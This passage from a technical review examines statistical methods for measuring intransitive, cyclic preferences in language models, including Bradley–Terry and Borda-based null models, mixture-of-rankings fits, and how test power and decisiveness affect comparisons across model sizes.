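A Bradley–Terry fit chooses utilities so that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the simulations, the win totals therefore have the right averages but vary around them. This variation raises the average of sᵢ² by the variance of sᵢ, which gives

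average number of simulated cycles = observed number of cycles − ½ Σ Var(sᵢ)

With n options, the variance of each total is at most (n − 1)/4, so the observed cycle rate can exceed the simulated one by at most 3/(4(n − 2)). That limit is 75 percentage points for three options, 1.6 points for 50, and 0.15 points for 500, however contradictory the choices are.

Suppose a model sorts 300 options into three equal groups. It always prefers the first group to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and ranks the options within each group consistently. About 22% of triads are then cycles. The null model, which explains the same win totals by noise, also gives about 22%.

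Repeated answers distinguish the two models. If researchers ask each question twenty times, the model gives the same answer every time, while the null model's answers vary. When researchers keep only the majority answer to each question, the model still has cycles in 22% of triads, and the null model has roughly half as many. Researchers can also measure how far the strength of each preference differs from what the utilities predict. In simulations with a fixed number of options, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* found that tests based on these differences detected cyclic preferences much better than tests based on Kendall and Smith's cycle count.

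### Fewer cycles than the null model

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers. They compared the results with two null models that covered the same pairs the same number of times. One chose each answer at random with equal probability, and the other drew answers from each language model's fitted Bradley–Terry utilities.

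The coin-flip null has an expected cycle rate of 25.0%, and the Bradley–Terry null gave 16.1% to 19.9%. The eight real models had cycle rates of 3.8% to 12.7%, so all of them had a negative excess. Jee and Shaw conclude that the models are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

This result could not have occurred if each model had answered every pair once and the researchers had fitted the utilities by maximum likelihood, because the number of observed cycles would then have at least matched the simulated average. Jee and Shaw instead chose pairs with an algorithm that increasingly matched films of similar estimated strength, then concentrated on boundaries in the upper quarter of the ranking. The triads with three answered pairs therefore probably contain many films that the fitted utilities place close together. The null model simulates those choices as near coin flips, while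 the real models' choices formed fewer cycles. The negative excess is good evidence against random choice among these films, but weaker evidence that one ranking fits the whole list.

Okahara and colleagues warn that cycles in the choices distort the fitted Bradley–Terry model, so distance from that model is an unreliable measure of intransitivity. The model can represent a stable departure from the ranking only as noise, and the simulations then spread that noise over all the pairs.

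Other checks in the film study show that a model can answer decisively without being consistent. At temperature 0, the models gave the majority answer in 96% to 100% of repeated questions, but fitted utilities predicted only 69% to 83% of choices on held-out pairs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed its answer in 400 calls, yet its film rankings from five separate runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83, the lowest of the eight models. Random answers can't easily explain those differences between runs, but the choice of pairs and the order of the films can.

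Jee and Shaw's main text gives cycle rates only as a range, so it doesn't show whether larger models had fewer cycles. It does report that larger models chose critically acclaimed films over commercially successful ones 78% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% to 77% for smaller models. Within each developer's pair of models, the gap was 7 to 18 points. Greater agreement with critics could lower the cycle rate, but that agreement could equally come from stronger preferences or from knowing more about obscure films.

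### The deficit from strong transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used repeated answers and a different measure of violations. They tested seven models with public weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers, so contradictory answers there must include factual mistakes.

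Each task has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triads. Every model answered each pair several times in both orders under each of four versions of the prompt. Random letters replaced the usual labels A and B.

Chawla and colleagues first order the items by Borda count, an item's average share of wins against all the others. For three items A, B and C in that order, the deficit from strong stochastic transitivity is

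deficit = max( max(P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)) − P(A ≻ C), 0 )

They average this deficit over all triads. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 75%, the deficit is 0.05. The model's majority choices still fit a ranking, but its preference for A over C falls short of the 80% that strong transitivity requires. If it picked A over C only 20% of the time, its majority choices would form a cycle and the deficit would be 0.60.

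Sampling noise also creates deficits, so the average deficit means little without a null model. In Chawla and colleagues' null model, the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their Borda counts and never falls as the gap widens. They fit the best such curve that passes through 50% at a gap of zero, without assuming a normal or logistic shape. They then simulate 1,000 sets of answers (a bootstrap) and calculate the average deficit for each.

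The real deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling different prompts could create such a pattern even if each prompt produced a consistent ranking. To check this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, with new Borda counts and a new null model each time. The excess remained, and its median over the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. This is strong evidence that neither prompt wording nor position bias explains the whole result.

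### What rejecting the null model rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices under any independent and identically distributed noise. This may not hold if some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. A then beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63%, and A beats C 74%. The deficit is 0.18, although a single ranking correctly predicts every majority choice.

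A strong-transitivity deficit doesn't rule out the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model allows unequal noise. As Okahara and colleagues explain, an overall ranking requires only weak stochastic transitivity, which means that a model favouring A over B and B over C must also favour A over C, by any margin. Excess violations of this weak rule would therefore be more direct evidence against a ranking than excess strong-transitivity deficits.

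The null model also relies on an approximation. A gap of 0.02 in Borda counts can come from a near-certain preference between two isolated items or a slight preference between two items with many close rivals, but the null model gives both pairs the same choice probability. Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for utilities that lie close together relative to the scale on which choice probabilities curve, so it is least justified for decisive models. Running the test on simulated choosers with known utilities would show how often it wrongly rejects a single utility function.

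### Several rankings instead of one

Choices that no single ranking explains might still come from a mix of several rankings. Suppose a model answers each question by picking one of three rankings at random and following it: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. Reducing the noise within each ranking would not remove the cycle. The same thing can happen when people vote, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox.

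Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings. Each ranking has a weight, which is the probability that it is selected for a given answer. The answer is then either a fair coin toss or a choice based on the selected ranking's Bradley–Terry utilities. The coin toss allows for cases in which a language model writes that it is choosing at random. The researchers used the weights to calculate an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 5 if all five have equal weight.

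On the car dilemmas, the effective number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. On factual tasks, some of the multiple rankings look like persistent confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its dominant ranking.

To test whether the extra rankings only fitted noise, the researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choice probabilities in each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture of rankings predicted at least as well as both a standard Bradley–Terry model and one that also treated some choices as coin tosses. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas. This supports the claim that a single Bradley–Terry utility function misses some regular structure in the choices.

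The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to models having nearly one ranking on those tasks, but they also estimate 3.49 effective rankings for OLMo 3 7B on jokes, where the fit converged poorly, and 4.86 for the same model on populations. So more rankings didn't always come with much better predictions.

The null test and the mixture also give conflicting results in some cases. The null test rejected a single utility function for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, with one of the larger excesses (0.077), but the mixture found only one ranking. The mixture also found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, despite an excess of 0.033. Something other than a mixture must explain these excesses, such as unequal noise, comparisons on several dimensions or errors in the null model.

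Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They also have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings exist inside the models. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the estimates near five are the least reliable.

### Why p-values are not a scale of coherence

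A statistically significant excess can be very small. The excess of 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B means that its average deficit was 0.02 percentage points above the null model's. The largest excess was more than 400 times as big, but both count as rejections of the null model.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* gives a formula for the probability of detecting cyclic preferences, known as the power of the test. It applies to comparisons with numerical results, such as the margin in a basketball game, but the logic carries over to repeated choices. For K options and m comparisons per pair, the power depends approximately on

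K × m × ψ² / (2σ²)

where ψ² is the average squared size of the cyclic part of the preferences and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose ψ² is 1% of σ² and there are 50 options. At the 5% significance level, the test detects the cyclic part 8% of the time with one comparison per pair, 35% with five, 81% with ten and almost always with twenty.

Halving σ has the same effect as making four times as many comparisons. With five comparisons per pair, it raises the test's power from 35% to more than 99.9%, although the cyclic part is unchanged. If larger models are less noisy, a chart of p-values could make them look less coherent when only the test has become more sensitive. A weak model may also pass the test because its noise hides its contradictions.

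Plotting the size of the excess avoids the dependence on sample size but not on decisiveness. The next table shows the true deficit, with no sampling error, for two triads. In both, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C start at 1. The log-odds of A over C start at 0.5 in the first triad and −0.5 in the second, which makes the second a loop. Each row multiplies all three starting log-odds by a single factor, as a lower temperature would.

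| Log-odds multiplied by | Deficit when A still beats C | Deficit when C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The cyclic share of the log-odds is constant down each column, but the deficit is not. In the first triad, it rises and then falls, because all the probabilities eventually approach 100%. In the second, it rises towards its maximum of 1. A curve of excess deficits could therefore bend, peak or level off for the same reasons as a curve of cycle rates. To interpret such a curve, researchers would need to show decisiveness alongside it or compare models at similar levels of decisiveness.

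### Excess intransitivity and model size

No published study appears to have plotted excess intransitivity against capability. Wang and colleagues test the widest range of models, but they measure coherence by the cycle rate itself. Chawla and colleagues report an excess for each model and task without analysing it by size. As a rough first look, the table averages their median excesses for jokes, car dilemmas and city populations.

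| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average excess deficit |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 | 0.071 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 14 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 0.036 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 0.018 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 35 | 0.034 |

The rank correlation between size and excess is about −0.85, so the larger models in this sample tend to depart less from a single utility function, even after a correction for sampling noise. This is some evidence that consistency really improves. However, the seven models come from five developers and several generations, and only some reason before answering. Qwen 3.6 35B also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and counting only those would weaken the correlation.

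Comparisons between models from the same developer give mixed results. Gemma 4 31B has a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B has a smaller excess than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and populations, but more than twice the excess on the car dilemmas (0.086 versus 0.039). In both pairs, the larger model is also newer, so size may not be the cause. There is no matching measure of decisiveness for these excesses, and the deficit can shrink when preferences become either very weak or very strong.
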